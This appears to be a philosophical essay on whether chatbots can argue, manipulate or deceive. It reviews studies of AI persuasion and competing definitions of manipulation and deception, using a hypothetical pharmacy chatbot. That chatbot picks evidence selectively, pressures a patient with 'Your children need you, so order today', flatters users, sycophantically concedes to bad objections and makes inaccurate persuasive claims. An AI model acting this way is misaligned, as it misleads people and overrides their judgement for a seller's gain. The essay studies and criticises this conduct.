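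The moral case for allowing chatbots to argue with people builds on this. Influence usually wrongs people by bypassing their judgement, for example by frightening them or hiding something from them. But a hearer can judge an argument for himself and reject it if he finds a flaw. So if the patient checks the chatbot's argument and accepts it, he has changed his own mind and has no grounds for complaint about what the chatbot did.

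This defence works even if the sceptics are right about language models. The chatbot doesn't have to believe the premises, because the patient can check for himself whether they are true. Nor does it have to intend or feel anything. Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that its output is meaningless, the patient has interpreted that output as an argument, and he can check that argument.

One might object that the chatbot can't rationally persuade anyone. Philosophers who write about online persuasion often say that one person rationally persuades another if she changes his attitude only by giving him reasons, he changes it because he recognises those reasons, and she intends all of this. A system without intentions can't meet the last condition. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, avoids the problem by treating AI as a persuasive technology, like radio or television, and saying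 that whoever uses it does the persuading. The pharmacy may not know which argument the patient received, but it can still intend its customers to change their minds because of some reasons or other. On this view, the pharmacy is persuading the patient, though nobody there has thought of the argument he received.

### Where the argument depends on trust

McKenna thinks we can assess an argument without knowing its source if it rests on purely logical or conceptual points, or if we already know enough to judge its factual claims. Otherwise, we usually have to ask how credible the source is. The proof in the bottle is the first kind of argument. The patient's argument looks like the second, but it depends on more than its three stated premises. His cuff must fit, he must have taken the readings properly, his doctor's threshold must be right for someone like him, and nothing in his medical history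 can make this drug dangerous. He can check some of these assumptions, but he first has to notice them.

His argument also differs from the proof in that further information could undermine it, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever else we learn. The patient's premises only make his conclusion more reasonable, and another fact could remove that support even if they are all true. For example, the ibuprofen he takes for his knee may be raising his blood pressure, so it might be better to stop that before starting another drug. He could check every sentence in the chatbot's reply and never think of this. To accept the conclusion, he has to assume that nothing important is missing, and he is relying on the source for that.

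The choice of evidence matters too. Suppose his notebook has twelve readings and the first nine average 135 over 84. All twelve average about 141 over 87, so it is much less clear that his blood pressure "stays above 140 over 90". The statement about the last three readings is still true. There might be a good reason to use only those, such as a change in his health, or the chatbot might have used them because they make a better case for buying pills.

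Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads 90 per cent of the time. If someone reports that her first three tosses were heads, that is good evidence of bias, because the biased coin gives this result 73 per cent of the time and the fair one only 12.5 per cent. But if she tossed the coin a hundred times and picked out three heads to report, her report is almost no evidence either way, because either coin would almost certainly have given her three heads to pick. The same three results can therefore be good evidence or almost none, depending on how she chose them.

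Language models make this problem worse because they can produce arguments for almost anything. McKenna points out that a chatbot will argue that eating meat is wrong, harmless, or morally right, depending on what the user asks for. He compares such systems to the sophists of ancient Greece, who are remembered, perhaps unfairly, as arguers for hire. If the pharmacy's chatbot would have found three plausible reasons to start the drug whatever the patient's notebook contained, the fact that it found three is little evidence that he should start it.

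This isn't a reason to ignore the argument. A salesman also picks out the evidence that suits him, and he is less likely than a chatbot to give the opposing case when asked. The patient can ask the chatbot for the best reasons not to take the drug, and if it mentions the ibuprofen, he is better informed. But the pharmacy may have told the chatbot to play down such reasons, and he can't see its instructions. McKenna also finds no general reason to trust chatbots less than people, since people lie and make mistakes too. That may be right, but then the patient should judge this chatbot as he would any other adviser with something to sell, and he can no longer say that the source doesn't matter.

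### Arguing as something one can lose

So far the question has been whether the argument gives the patient a good reason. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that arguing with someone also means entering a relationship with them, which provides a different objection to chatbots.

*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026) applies Habermas's theory to chatbots. According to Habermas, a speaker who tells somebody something claims that it is true, that it is appropriate for her to say it given their social relationship, and that she is sincere. Her hearer can challenge any of these claims. If a doctor tells the patient to start the drug, he can ask for evidence that it works or why she is prescribing for him when he is another doctor's patient. She can answer both challenges with reasons. She can't prove her sincerity by argument, but she can show it by how she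 behaves, for instance by telling him about a cheaper drug that works as well.

Habermas distinguishes communicative action, in which people try to reach an understanding and coordinate what they do, from strategic action, in which someone picks the best means to a fixed goal. The two differ in how the speaker responds when the hearer has the better argument. A doctor acting communicatively has to be prepared to let the patient change her mind. If he tells her he takes ibuprofen, she may withdraw her advice. A salesman who would keep finding new arguments for the same coat, whatever the customer said, is acting strategically, even if each argument is good.

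Monti argues that chatbots can't raise such claims themselves. They have no experience of the world to support a claim to truth, no social relationship with the user that would make it appropriate for them to speak, and no inner states to be sincere about. He accepts that their conversations are impressive and that their output derives indirectly from claims people made in the training texts. He calls them "linguistic machines", meaning speakers that perform communication without being communicative agents.

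Monti also argues that chatbots can't reconsider their own rules. If developers ban a word, he says, the chatbot can't use it, contest the ban or revise it. A call-centre worker whose manager forbids her to mention a rival product can object, break the rule or resign. A conversation with a chatbot can therefore convince the person but nobody on the other side, even if the chatbot produces sentences about having changed its mind.

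These arguments may also count against books whose authors are dead. A reader of *On Liberty* can't change John Stuart Mill's mind, but nobody thinks the book has lost its force. Monti could reply that Mill once made those claims and faced his critics, whereas nobody has ever made the chatbot's argument about the patient. That is a real difference, but it is hard to see why it should matter to someone who only wants to know whether the argument is good. Most of us would keep using a proof even after learning that its author had never been willing to discuss it.

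Chatbots also seem to lose arguments often, as when the patient corrects one of his readings and the chatbot recalculates the average. But a system that gives way to a good objection may also give way to a bad one. Suppose the patient then says "My cousin says all these pills are poison", and the chatbot agrees that he has every reason to avoid them. This second concession suggests that it was responding to his disapproval. A person who was open to losing in Habermas's sense would give up a claim because of the reasons against it. One can test whether a chatbot does the same, whatever one thinks about its inner life.

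Monti thinks better explanations would help a little. A chatbot that showed which training sources had most influenced its answer would at least treat the user as someone entitled to reasons. But he thinks it still wouldn't be a partner in trying to understand something, because it shares no life with the user and can't reflect on its own claims.

How much this matters depends on what the argument is for. Habermas developed his account of discourse largely to explain how moral and political norms get their authority. He held that a norm is valid only if everyone could accept it as a participant in a practical discussion. Suppose a council wants to close a street to cars and gives residents a chatbot that argues for the closure. One resident objects that her disabled neighbour couldn't get to hospital. The chatbot replies sympathetically, and the plan doesn't change. The chatbot may have given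 her excellent reasons, but the council can't claim it discussed the closure with her unless someone at the council read her objection and could have dropped the plan because of it.

The patient wants to know whether to take a pill, not to agree on a rule with the pharmacy. A good argument can help him decide even if nobody behind it was prepared to be proved wrong. Habermas's theory therefore seems to show that a chatbot's argument can't replace a discussion between people, but it doesn't show that the argument is a bad reason to believe something.

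Monti also worries about vocabulary, and checking the premises wouldn't remove this worry. He draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who thought people work out what they want partly by choosing words of praise and blame for their motives. Suppose a woman is wondering whether to have her elderly mother live with her. A chatbot might describe her reluctance as "healthy boundaries" or as "putting yourself first". The phrase she adopts may settle her decision, though neither is a premise and she couldn't look up which is correct. A friend would suggest words too, but he would have to live among people who use them, and she might persuade him that his were unfair. Monti says developers can steer the values that chatbots express, and he fears that whoever controls them could come to dominate the language in which people think about their lives.

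### Giving good reasons and still doing wrong

Discussions of manipulation often use rational persuasion as the example of innocent influence. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, argues that it isn't always innocent. In one of his examples, taken from George Tsai, Peter wants his daughter Claire to go to law school instead of studying philosophy, so he bombards her with arguments for law. The arguments may be good, and it may be rational for Claire to accept them. But she also feels pressure from her father, who gives them to her before she has had a chance to think the decision through for herself. Tsai says this interferes with her own engagement with the reasons.

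McKenna adds the case of Craig, who has a chronic illness. His doctor spends a long time explaining the benefits of a device for managing it. The doctor doesn't have the illness, so he can't say much about what living with the device would be like. He also decides which treatments Craig can get. McKenna thinks the doctor fails to respect Craig's autonomy by pressing these arguments on him, even if they are good and Craig would be rational to accept them.

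These examples could support a defence of chatbots that seems right for some conversations. Peter's arguments put pressure on Claire because he is her father and she cares what he thinks. Craig could ignore a chatbot's advice without having to face it afterwards. It has no feelings to hurt and no power over him, so he might consider its reasons more freely than his doctor's. But a chatbot can carry the power of the organisation behind it. If Craig's health insurer used one to recommend the device, he might feel pressure to accept because he worried that the insurer would hold a refusal against him, even if the chatbot itself exerted no pressure.

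An argument can also come at the wrong time. The patient asked whether he should start the drug, so he can hardly complain that the chatbot gave him an argument. It would be different if he had only looked at a page about antidepressants and the chatbot had opened a window with four reasons to start taking them. People generally think a stranger has no business arguing with them about such things uninvited, however good the reasons. A tactful friend would notice that he wasn't ready to talk about it. A system that only simulates understanding might pick up some of the same signs from what he types, but it would hold back only if the pharmacy wanted it to.

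An argument can also mislead someone even when all its premises are true. Suppose the chatbot tells the patient that a certain brand has been on sale for thirty years, that thousands of doctors prescribe it, and that it performed well in a large trial. He wrongly concludes that it works better than the cheap version, because the chatbot didn't mention that both have the same active ingredient. McKenna notes that a persuader can hide this kind of selection behind an impartial style. For example, a historian may appear to list the plain facts about a hero while choosing only those that flatter him. A politician does something similar when he talks about jobs in one town and gay rights in another, leaving out whatever each audience would dislike. A chatbot could do this separately for every voter, and no voter could easily find out what it had told the others.

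None of this depends on whether the chatbot understands anything. A human pharmacist could leave out the same fact, and a human canvasser could ring at the wrong moment. The examples show that checking an argument isn't enough to tell whether it was right to give it, so the simple defence of chatbots fails. But they don't show that an argument is worse when there is no mind behind it, because the wrong lies in how and when somebody uses the argument, and on whom.

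The number of arguments may matter more than who makes them. McKenna imagines public debate as a "marketplace of arguments", which works well when it offers people a fair sample of the arguments on each side. People take time to think of arguments and get them published. A company with a powerful model can produce huge numbers of them in minutes, and only a few companies can afford to build such models. They could therefore distort the whole sample, even if they meant well and every argument in it was respectable. McKenna also considers a fear based on Mill, that people who get their arguments from machines will hold opinions they can't defend. He is less sure about this, because it's unclear why having a machine that can argue would make people stop arguing themselves. The patient who asks for the case against the drug, for example, may come to understand his decision better than one who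 just obeys his doctor.

### How chatbots change people's minds

The whole defence assumes that people who change their minds after talking to a chatbot do so because of the reasons it gives. Reading the conversations can't establish this because, as McKenna points out, a message may contain excellent arguments and still persuade for some other reason. For example, a voter who reads ten statistics about the railways may come to support nationalisation because the message sounds like something people like her would say.

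People persuaded by a warm or flattering message may still have been persuaded by reasons. McKenna discusses Dan Kahan's suggestion that scientists should present climate change to conservatives as a business opportunity. This framing may remove an obstacle that kept them from taking the evidence seriously, and if they then change their minds because of the evidence, they are being rational. To find out whether the evidence or the framing persuaded them, researchers have to vary the messages and compare the effects.

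The best-known early experiment is by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), who recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue against it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. In follow-up experiments, the conversations still reduced belief when the model didn't try to build rapport, but not when it had to argue without facts and evidence. This gives some support to the view that people respond to reasons. But a later study by some of the same researchers found that chatbots can also make people believe conspiracy theories, so people may be responding to whatever looks like evidence to them.

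*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, examined this on a much larger scale. Nearly 77,000 people talked to one of 19 models about political issues. The researchers assigned the models' instructions at random, so they could compare people's opinions afterwards with the average number of factual claims each set of instructions produced. Instructions that produced more claims tended to persuade people more. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51 per cent, and changing the instructions by as much as 27 per cent. In the experiment that followed people up, roughly two-fifths of the effect remained after a month.

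But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This is a problem for the view that people were weighing reasons, because a false statistic isn't a reason to support a policy, although it may look exactly like one. If people had been checking the claims, the less accurate models would probably have lost some of their persuasive power. The results suggest that people accepted claims without checking them. They don't prove that the false claims did the persuading, since the same conversations contained many true ones, and instructions that produce more claims may also change a model's tone. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* predicts more inaccurate persuasion, arguing that AI will become far more persuasive than human beings and that such systems may well not be reliably truthful.

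In 2025, McKenna described AI as about as persuasive as people in many settings. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report that newer systems beat even experts. Their four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about something neutral. Compared with the control chat, ordinary people recruited online moved opinion by 4.7 points more, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had helped to choose the topics, had prepared for about eight hours each, and could win up to £1,000.

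The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still lost by 4.1 points. The AI's replies in the first experiment had averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. So the researchers also limited an AI system to roughly human length and speed. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7.

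This suggests that the AI's advantage over a well-prepared debater was room for more arguments, rather than better arguments word for word. The experiment limited length and speed together, so it can't separate the effect of more information from the impression that a long, instant, detailed answer makes. An effect of information would be evidence that people respond to reasons, because someone who hears ten good reasons should usually change her mind more than someone who hears two. The coached debaters made about 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation than before, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily have been chance. They had started from only about three claims each, so the increase may have been too small to matter.

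Six replies of 294 words come to nearly 1,800 words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need more than seven minutes to read them, and the conversations typically lasted about fourteen, which would leave her little time to look anything up. The defence of a chatbot's arguments relied on the hearer's ability to check them, but the feature that seems to make the AI so persuasive also makes checking harder. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who already knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. The more knowledgeable group may have been better at spotting weak claims, or they may have heard the arguments before.

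Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the AI against professional canvassers from a British fundraising company, and the AI was more than three times as effective at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. So its effect isn't limited to the opinions people report to researchers. It is harder to tell from a donation whether someone responded to reasons. Facts about what the money buys are reasons to give, but people also give because they feel sorry for somebody or find it hard to say no.

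In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) used Habermas's theory to study how models argue. They had three older models reply to posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. They then used software to look for nine social features in the replies, such as sharing knowledge, offering support and expressing trust. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust in the person they were answering, often with a phrase like "I understand your perspective". Trust was the second rarest feature in the human comments that had changed someone's mind. Knowledge and similarity were more common in those comments than in other human comments. The models also tended to match the social features of the original post.

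Crowdworkers who compared the two kinds of reply judged the model's more likely to change the poster's mind in 83 per cent of cases. But the original posters never saw these replies, so the study measured what other people expected to be persuasive, not what persuaded anyone. It also can't show whether the friendly phrases made the difference, since the two kinds of reply differed in many other ways. Dönmez and Falenska describe an earlier study in which people rated arguments containing knowledge as particularly persuasive. That finding fits the results on conspiracy theories better than the idea that persuasion comes mostly from rapport.

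It also seems odd to call this communicative action. For Habermas, someone who says she understands your perspective claims to mean it and has to be willing to learn from you. If a system produces the phrase because it helps change people's minds, that is closer to what he called strategic action, even if a good argument follows. The phrase might relax readers enough to consider the argument fairly, as Kahan hopes his framing will, but it might also make them less inclined to check it.

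A more direct test would vary the quality of the arguments. Researchers could give some people sound arguments and others arguments of the same length and tone that contain a false premise or leave out something important. Half of each group would get a day to check them. If people were moved by reasons, the sound arguments should keep most of their effect after that day and the bad ones should lose much of theirs. If both kept most of their effect, the patient might still have been right to accept the argument about his blood pressure, because it has only three stated premises and he can ring his doctor. But it would be a mistake to assume that most people who change their minds after 1,800 words from a chatbot are similarly justified.

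## Can there be manipulation or deception without intention?

The chatbot's fourth reply to the patient was "Your children need you, so order today." If a salesman said this to a frightened man, most people would call it manipulation. But suppose that nobody at the pharmacy wrote, requested or expected the sentence, and that the chatbot has no intentions. Under some leading definitions, nobody has then manipulated the patient, though he read the same words and may still order the pills.

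### Accounts that require an intention

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) describes Robert Noggle's influential account of manipulation as trickery, in which a manipulator intends to trick someone into violating a norm of belief, desire or emotion. For example, a scammer who texts a woman for money while pretending to be her relative is trying to give her a false belief. A salesman may know that a patient could just as well order tomorrow, and try to make him too frightened to wait. Noggle later revised the account so that the manipulator intends to cause a mistake, mainly to cover people who manipulate by pressure.

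Deception is traditionally defined as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false, so it requires an intention too. Tarsney (2024) points out in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that, on this definition, a deceiver must both intend to produce a certain belief and believe that it would be false. Not all philosophers accept the definition, but it explains why someone who passes on her own mistake isn't a deceiver.

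If a language model has no beliefs or intentions, these accounts imply that it can't manipulate or deceive anyone. But people can still use it to manipulate or deceive. If the pharmacy's managers told the chatbot to frighten customers into ordering, they intended the trick and the chatbot was their tool. Klenk thinks the trickery account works well in such cases, but not in two other kinds of case.

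In the first case, someone manipulates people unwittingly. Software can show visitors several versions of a web page and automatically keep whichever sells most. That version may contain a trick, such as a cancel button that is almost impossible to find. The site's owner wanted sales and may never have looked at how the page got them. In the second case, manipulation emerges from the system's own automated behaviour. If the chatbot mentions children to frightened men because this has worked on them before, and nobody knows that it does this, there may be no intention to trick anyone.

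These arguments concern two different wrongs, since manipulation needn't involve deception. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, argues that the two only partly overlap. In one of his examples, a mother gets her way over something trivial that isn't her business by reminding her daughter how hard it was to raise her. This works even though the daughter sees exactly what her mother is doing.

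Radim Bělohrad holds that all manipulators deceive, because they hide their intentions, and that influence someone sees through but can't resist is coercion. Cohen replies that a man who commits adultery after an open attempt to seduce him can't claim that anyone forced him. If Bělohrad were right, a chatbot without intentions couldn't manipulate anyone, because it would have none to hide. But the mother's case supports Cohen, because "Your children need you" could get the patient to order even if he knows that the shop wants his money.

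### Taking intention out

Pepp, Sterken and colleagues defend an account of manipulation without intention in their chapter *Manipulative Machines*, which they summarise in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024). They imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people, measured by how long they watch and how often they click. After some training, the algorithm shows Americans of all political views propaganda calling for insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos, while others are horrified but can't look away. The engineer did not foresee this. The algorithm, but not the engineer, seems to have manipulated at least the horrified viewers.

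The simplest way to allow for unintentional manipulation is to define manipulation as influence that bypasses someone's rational decision-making, but this definition is too broad. Daniel has been sober for three months and has left a relationship that revolved around drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger's appearance has changed what Daniel wants without any reasoning on his part, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

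Pepp and her colleagues add a condition to deal with this. The behaviour must bypass people's rational decision-making, and it must occur partly because it tends to do so. The algorithm shows the propaganda partly because it keeps people watching longer than they would rationally choose to, whereas the effect of the stranger's face on Daniel does not explain why the face looks as it does.

The condition also correctly implies that harmless accidents aren't manipulation. Suppose the chatbot gives the patient a list of low-salt snacks, and seeing plain popcorn on it gives him a sudden craving to go to the cinema, so he goes. The list influenced him without giving him a reason to see a film. But popcorn was on the list because it can be low in salt, not because it sends people to the cinema, so he hasn't been manipulated.

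On this account, whether the fourth reply is manipulative depends on how the model came to produce it. Suppose the pharmacy tuned the model on sales figures, and appeals to people's children became more common because they got customers to order without thinking. The reply is then manipulative, even if nobody at the pharmacy knew. But the model may have produced the sentence because its training text contained many advertisements like it. Copywriters presumably kept using such lines because they worked, so the effect on readers is still part of the explanation, but a more distant part. The account needs a limit on how distant that effect can be, since much human writing survives because readers respond to it.

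It also matters what "bypassing" means. Klenk points out that people often accept testimony without conscious deliberation and usually aren't being manipulated when they do. A pharmacist may keep her answers short because she knows customers will take her word. If that counts as bypassing their rational decision-making, the extra condition won't keep her answers from counting as manipulative. Pepp and her colleagues could say that relying on someone with a good record is itself a rational way to decide. That seems right, but then we can't identify bypassing just by checking whether someone stopped to think.

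### Indifference to reasons

In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk defines manipulation as influence that aims at some effect, where the aim of revealing reasons to the person doesn't explain the choice of method. Manipulators may plan carefully, but they are indifferent to whether their method helps people see their reasons.

Klenk interprets the word "aims" in terms of function rather than intention. A website that makes it tiresome to cancel a subscription can have the function of keeping subscribers even if no individual intended it. Similarly, YouTube's "watch next" system has the function of holding people's attention, and whether a video gives people a reason to watch does not explain why the system selects it.

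On this reading, the popcorn isn't manipulative, because getting the patient to the cinema wasn't a function of the list. The fourth reply is manipulative if the chatbot's function is to sell pills and it produced the sentence because such sentences sell. It would be different if the chatbot mentioned his children to show him something he had overlooked, such as that he might one day be too ill to look after them, but that wouldn't explain why the reply includes the word "today".

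Klenk may disagree with Pepp and her colleagues about the chatbot's second reply, which argued from the patient's blood-pressure readings. Klenk discusses Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters good arguments only because she thinks this is the most effective way to win, and he thinks she is still manipulating them. By the same reasoning, if the pharmacy's system gives careful men arguments and frightened men appeals about their children because that is what sells to each, it manipulates both groups. On Pepp and her colleagues' account, it probably doesn't manipulate the careful men, because the arguments invite them to think.

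Klenk is right that something is wrong with such a system, since it would have dropped the arguments if frightening customers had worked better. But a man who checks a good argument and acts on it has hardly been wronged in the same way as one who orders in a panic. It seems better to say that the pharmacy has a manipulative policy but happens to treat some of its customers well.

Klenk's account may also imply that every persuasive chatbot is manipulative. If only a mind can aim to reveal reasons, and the chatbot has no mind, that aim never explains its outputs. Klenk says that avoiding too broad a category remains a challenge. The obvious solution is to read both halves of the definition in terms of function. If engineers fine-tuned a model to give relevant and accurate reasons, revealing reasons could be part of its outputs' function, just as Butlin and Viebahn think that describing the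 world could be.

Klenk suggests comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced if it had chosen its means in order to reveal reasons. For the patient, the alternative reply might have been "Ask your doctor about the ibuprofen before you order." The more the actual reply differs from that one, the stronger the case for calling it manipulative. The test is useful, but someone has to decide which reasons matter most to the patient.

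Carroll and colleagues try to keep the structure of intention without attributing an intention to the system. As Tarsney reports, they say that a system manipulates if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. One could test for this by comparing how the chatbot responds to different customers. If it mentions children to people who are hesitating, but not to people who are about to order anyway, it acts as if it were trying to push people into buying. It doesn't act as if it were trying to send anyone to the cinema, so the popcorn case again doesn't count as manipulation.

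Tarsney has two objections. First, a system's behaviour may consistently push people in one direction without fitting any coherent set of incentives. For example, a chatbot that frightened customers at random might still increase sales of pills. Second, manipulation needn't be covert, since people know what advertisements are for. Cohen's example of the mother and daughter supports this second objection, as does Klenk's example of an estate agent who bakes cookies before a viewing, because the buyers may know why the agent baked them. If the patient can see that "order today" is a sales tactic, Carroll and colleagues' definition seems not to count it as manipulation, because it isn't covert.

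### What people would endorse on reflection

Tarsney focuses on the effect on the hearer. He wants definitions that could support stricter rules for AI than we apply to people, for several reasons. We tolerate a lot of mild deception from one another. A lawyer tells a jury she is confident they will acquit, whatever she privately thinks, and a carmaker advertises a safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one. People expect this and allow for it. They are also roughly equal in intelligence, which limits how much they can gain from subtle tricks.

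Neither safeguard is reliable with AI. A system can write a different message for each of millions of people and answer their replies. It may become so good at selecting truths that it can badly mislead people without breaking any ordinary rule of honesty. People may also come to trust it blindly. Tarsney, for example, relies so much on navigation apps that one could easily send him past particular billboards or restaurants. He also doesn't expect competing persuaders to cancel each other out, because one political party might get a better system a few months before its rival.

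Strict rules might also be easier to enforce against AI. Tarsney quotes Owain Evans and colleagues, who suggest that AI systems could meet higher standards more consistently than people, that protecting a machine's right to lie may matter less than protecting a person's, and that machines could be cheaper to monitor.

Tarsney's definitions depend on what he calls semi-ideal conditions. A person is in these conditions for a given question or choice if she has seen all the available information relevant to it and has had enough time to think about it, given its difficulty. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet. She doesn't have to reason well or draw the right conclusions.

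A statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the hearer's beliefs further from those she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. It is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse in those conditions. In both cases, she endorses what is appropriate for herself as she actually is. For example, a patient with all the information would have no reason to ring his doctor, but he might well advise his less informed self to do so.

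Suppose the patient's daughter asks the chatbot whether the drug will bring her father's blood pressure below 140 over 90 within three months. She thinks the probability is 0.5. If she had seen all the evidence and had time to think, she would endorse 0.7. A reply that moves her to 0.6 isn't deceptive, because she ends up closer to 0.7. A reply that moves her to 0.3 is deceptive. So is one that moves her to 0.95, because it overshoots and leaves her further from 0.7 than she started.

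The answer sometimes depends on how we measure distance. The simplest measure is the difference between the two credences. Another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Tarsney mentions as a standard way to compare probabilities. If she would endorse *q* and actually has credence *p*, the divergence from the endorsed credence is

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

With *q* at 0.7, the two measures give these results:

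| Her credence | Absolute distance from 0.7 | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (before the reply) | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

If the reply leaves her credence at 0.88, it isn't deceptive by the first measure, because her credence is slightly closer to 0.7 than it was, but it is deceptive by the second, because the divergence has risen. The measures give different results whenever her credence ends up between about 0.86 and 0.90.

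This is because the divergence heavily penalises misplaced confidence. At 0.88, she gives the drug only a 12 per cent chance of failing, when she would endorse 30 per cent. Whether this is worse than being undecided depends on what she does with the belief. At 0.5 she would probably have her father keep checking his blood pressure, while at 0.88 she might not bother. So anyone who turned Tarsney's definition into a rule would have to decide how bad overconfidence is, because the definition doesn't settle that.

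We need the definition of manipulation to assess the chatbot's fourth reply to the patient. Suppose he would otherwise have asked his doctor about the ibuprofen and ordered next week, but the reply gets him to order tonight. The reply is manipulative if it tends to have this effect and he would consider ordering tonight the worse choice after seeing all the information. We can judge this without knowing what went on inside the chatbot.

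But suppose he would otherwise have put off treatment for years, and on reflection would be glad he ordered tonight. By Tarsney's definition, the same sentence is then not manipulative, although it worked by playing on the man's fear. Tarsney accepts that his definition concerns the outcome and not the process, because he thinks what matters is whether people end up where they would want to be on informed reflection. But many people would say the chatbot had manipulated the man for his own good. Klenk's definition and the one from Pepp's group can allow for this, unlike Tarsney's.

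Tarsney's definition also has trouble with accidents. On this definition, mentioning popcorn in a list of snacks isn't manipulative if the patient would endorse the evening at the cinema that it leads to. But the list is manipulative if he had meant to fill in his tax return, would have thought that the better choice, and tends to be distracted in this way by mentions of popcorn. It is absurd to call the list manipulative, even if it might be useful to know that lists of snacks distract him.

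One could avoid some of these results by judging influence by whether people end up with true beliefs and make good choices. Tarsney rejects this because it would invite paternalism. A system might hide the side effects of vaccines so that people reached the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe, and developers would have to decide which beliefs are justified. But under his own standard, if a man would still believe that a crystal lamp cures high blood pressure after seeing all the evidence, a true statement that makes him doubt it counts as deceptive. Tarsney could reply that we must accept this result if people are to make up their own minds. A better answer would be that the man has a right to hear the evidence and to reject it, so nobody wrongs him by telling him the truth.

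### Honest mistakes

Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions like Tarsney's treat honest mistakes as deception. In his example, it is Monday, but Mary's phone shows the wrong date and she thinks it is Tuesday. She tells John that they have to hurry to their Tuesday seminar. He laughs, but believes her when she shows him the phone. Such definitions count this as deception because she has moved him away from what he would believe with all the information. But if he later accused her of deceiving him, she could fairly reply that she had made the same mistake.

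Thormann imagines an AI model that learns from internet forums the false claim that there is a seahorse emoji. The model's internal state represents this claim as true, just as it does the claim that Paris is the capital of France. When a user asks about the emoji, the model outputs the claim with a link to a forum post. On Tarsney's definition this is deceptive, even though the output matches what the model internally represents as true.

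Tarsney's partial answer is that he isn't trying to capture the ordinary meaning of "deception". He describes deception and manipulation as forms of misleadingness, and he proposes that we treat AI statements as deceptive if they have certain effects. The user is equally wrong about the emoji whether the model made a mistake or contradicted a better representation it had of the facts. But the distinction matters for fixing the problem, because better sources might correct a mistake, whereas a system that learned to say false things because they sell pills needs a different training objective. "Misleading" seems a better word for what the two cases have in common.

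Leonard Dung's account, which Thormann also discusses, falls between Tarsney's and the traditional definition. Dung says an entity can deceive if it can cause false beliefs, or prevent true ones, and does so because those false beliefs help it achieve its goals. These goals need only be useful descriptions of how the entity behaves. His account resembles the condition Pepp and her colleagues add for manipulation, since the effect has to help explain the behaviour. Thormann says the seahorse answer would still count as deception if the model had the goal of pleasing users and the false belief helped it do so. One could reply that a link pleases users just as well when the claim is true, so the model's success doesn't depend on the belief being false.

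Thormann proposes putting something like belief and desire back into the definition, in a form that doesn't require a mind. He calls these states generalized beliefs and desires, or g-beliefs and g-desires. Their function is to together cause behaviour that tends to bring about what the system g-desires if what it g-believes is true. They must also combine flexibly, so that changing either can change the behaviour. A thermostat has very simple versions of both, because it responds to the temperature it measures and the temperature someone has set. An animal's alarm call that always triggers the same escape doesn't show that the animal has g-beliefs and g-desires.

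On this view, a system strategically deceives someone if it causes him to believe something false that it g-believes to be false. It must do this because it g-desires that he believe it and g-believes that its behaviour will make him believe it. The seahorse answer isn't strategic deception, since the model g-believes what it says. Neither is an opossum's feigning death if the opossum is only reacting automatically out of fear, nor a chatbot's agreeing with everyone because training rewarded agreement. But if the chatbot adjusted its flattery to what each person was likely to believe, it might qualify.

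Thormann's definition separates mistakes from deception much better than Tarsney's does, but it is hard to apply. To show that a chatbot deceived a patient by saying "These pills have no side effects," researchers would need evidence that it had an internal state marking the sentence as false, that it also had states about what the patient believes, and that those states about the patient helped to produce the sentence. If Tiehen is right that language models have no theory of mind, they may never have states of the second kind. A chatbot could still mislead thousands of people without them, by repeating whatever had sold pills before. So the definition would be more useful for finding systems that deliberately get around human control than for protecting customers.

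*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. In its method for auditing AI systems, the judge assesses deception without considering intention, because a transcript can't reveal it. Instead, the judge compares the conversation with documents and facts that the auditors have chosen. A system misrepresents something if what it says conflicts with these, or claims more certainty than they support, in a way that could affect what the user understands or decides. Omissions can count too. If the documents say that a plan is approved subject to a safety review, saying only "The plan is approved" may be misleading. Under this method, the seahorse answer could fail an audit if the reference material showed that the emoji doesn't exist and the answer mattered to the user.

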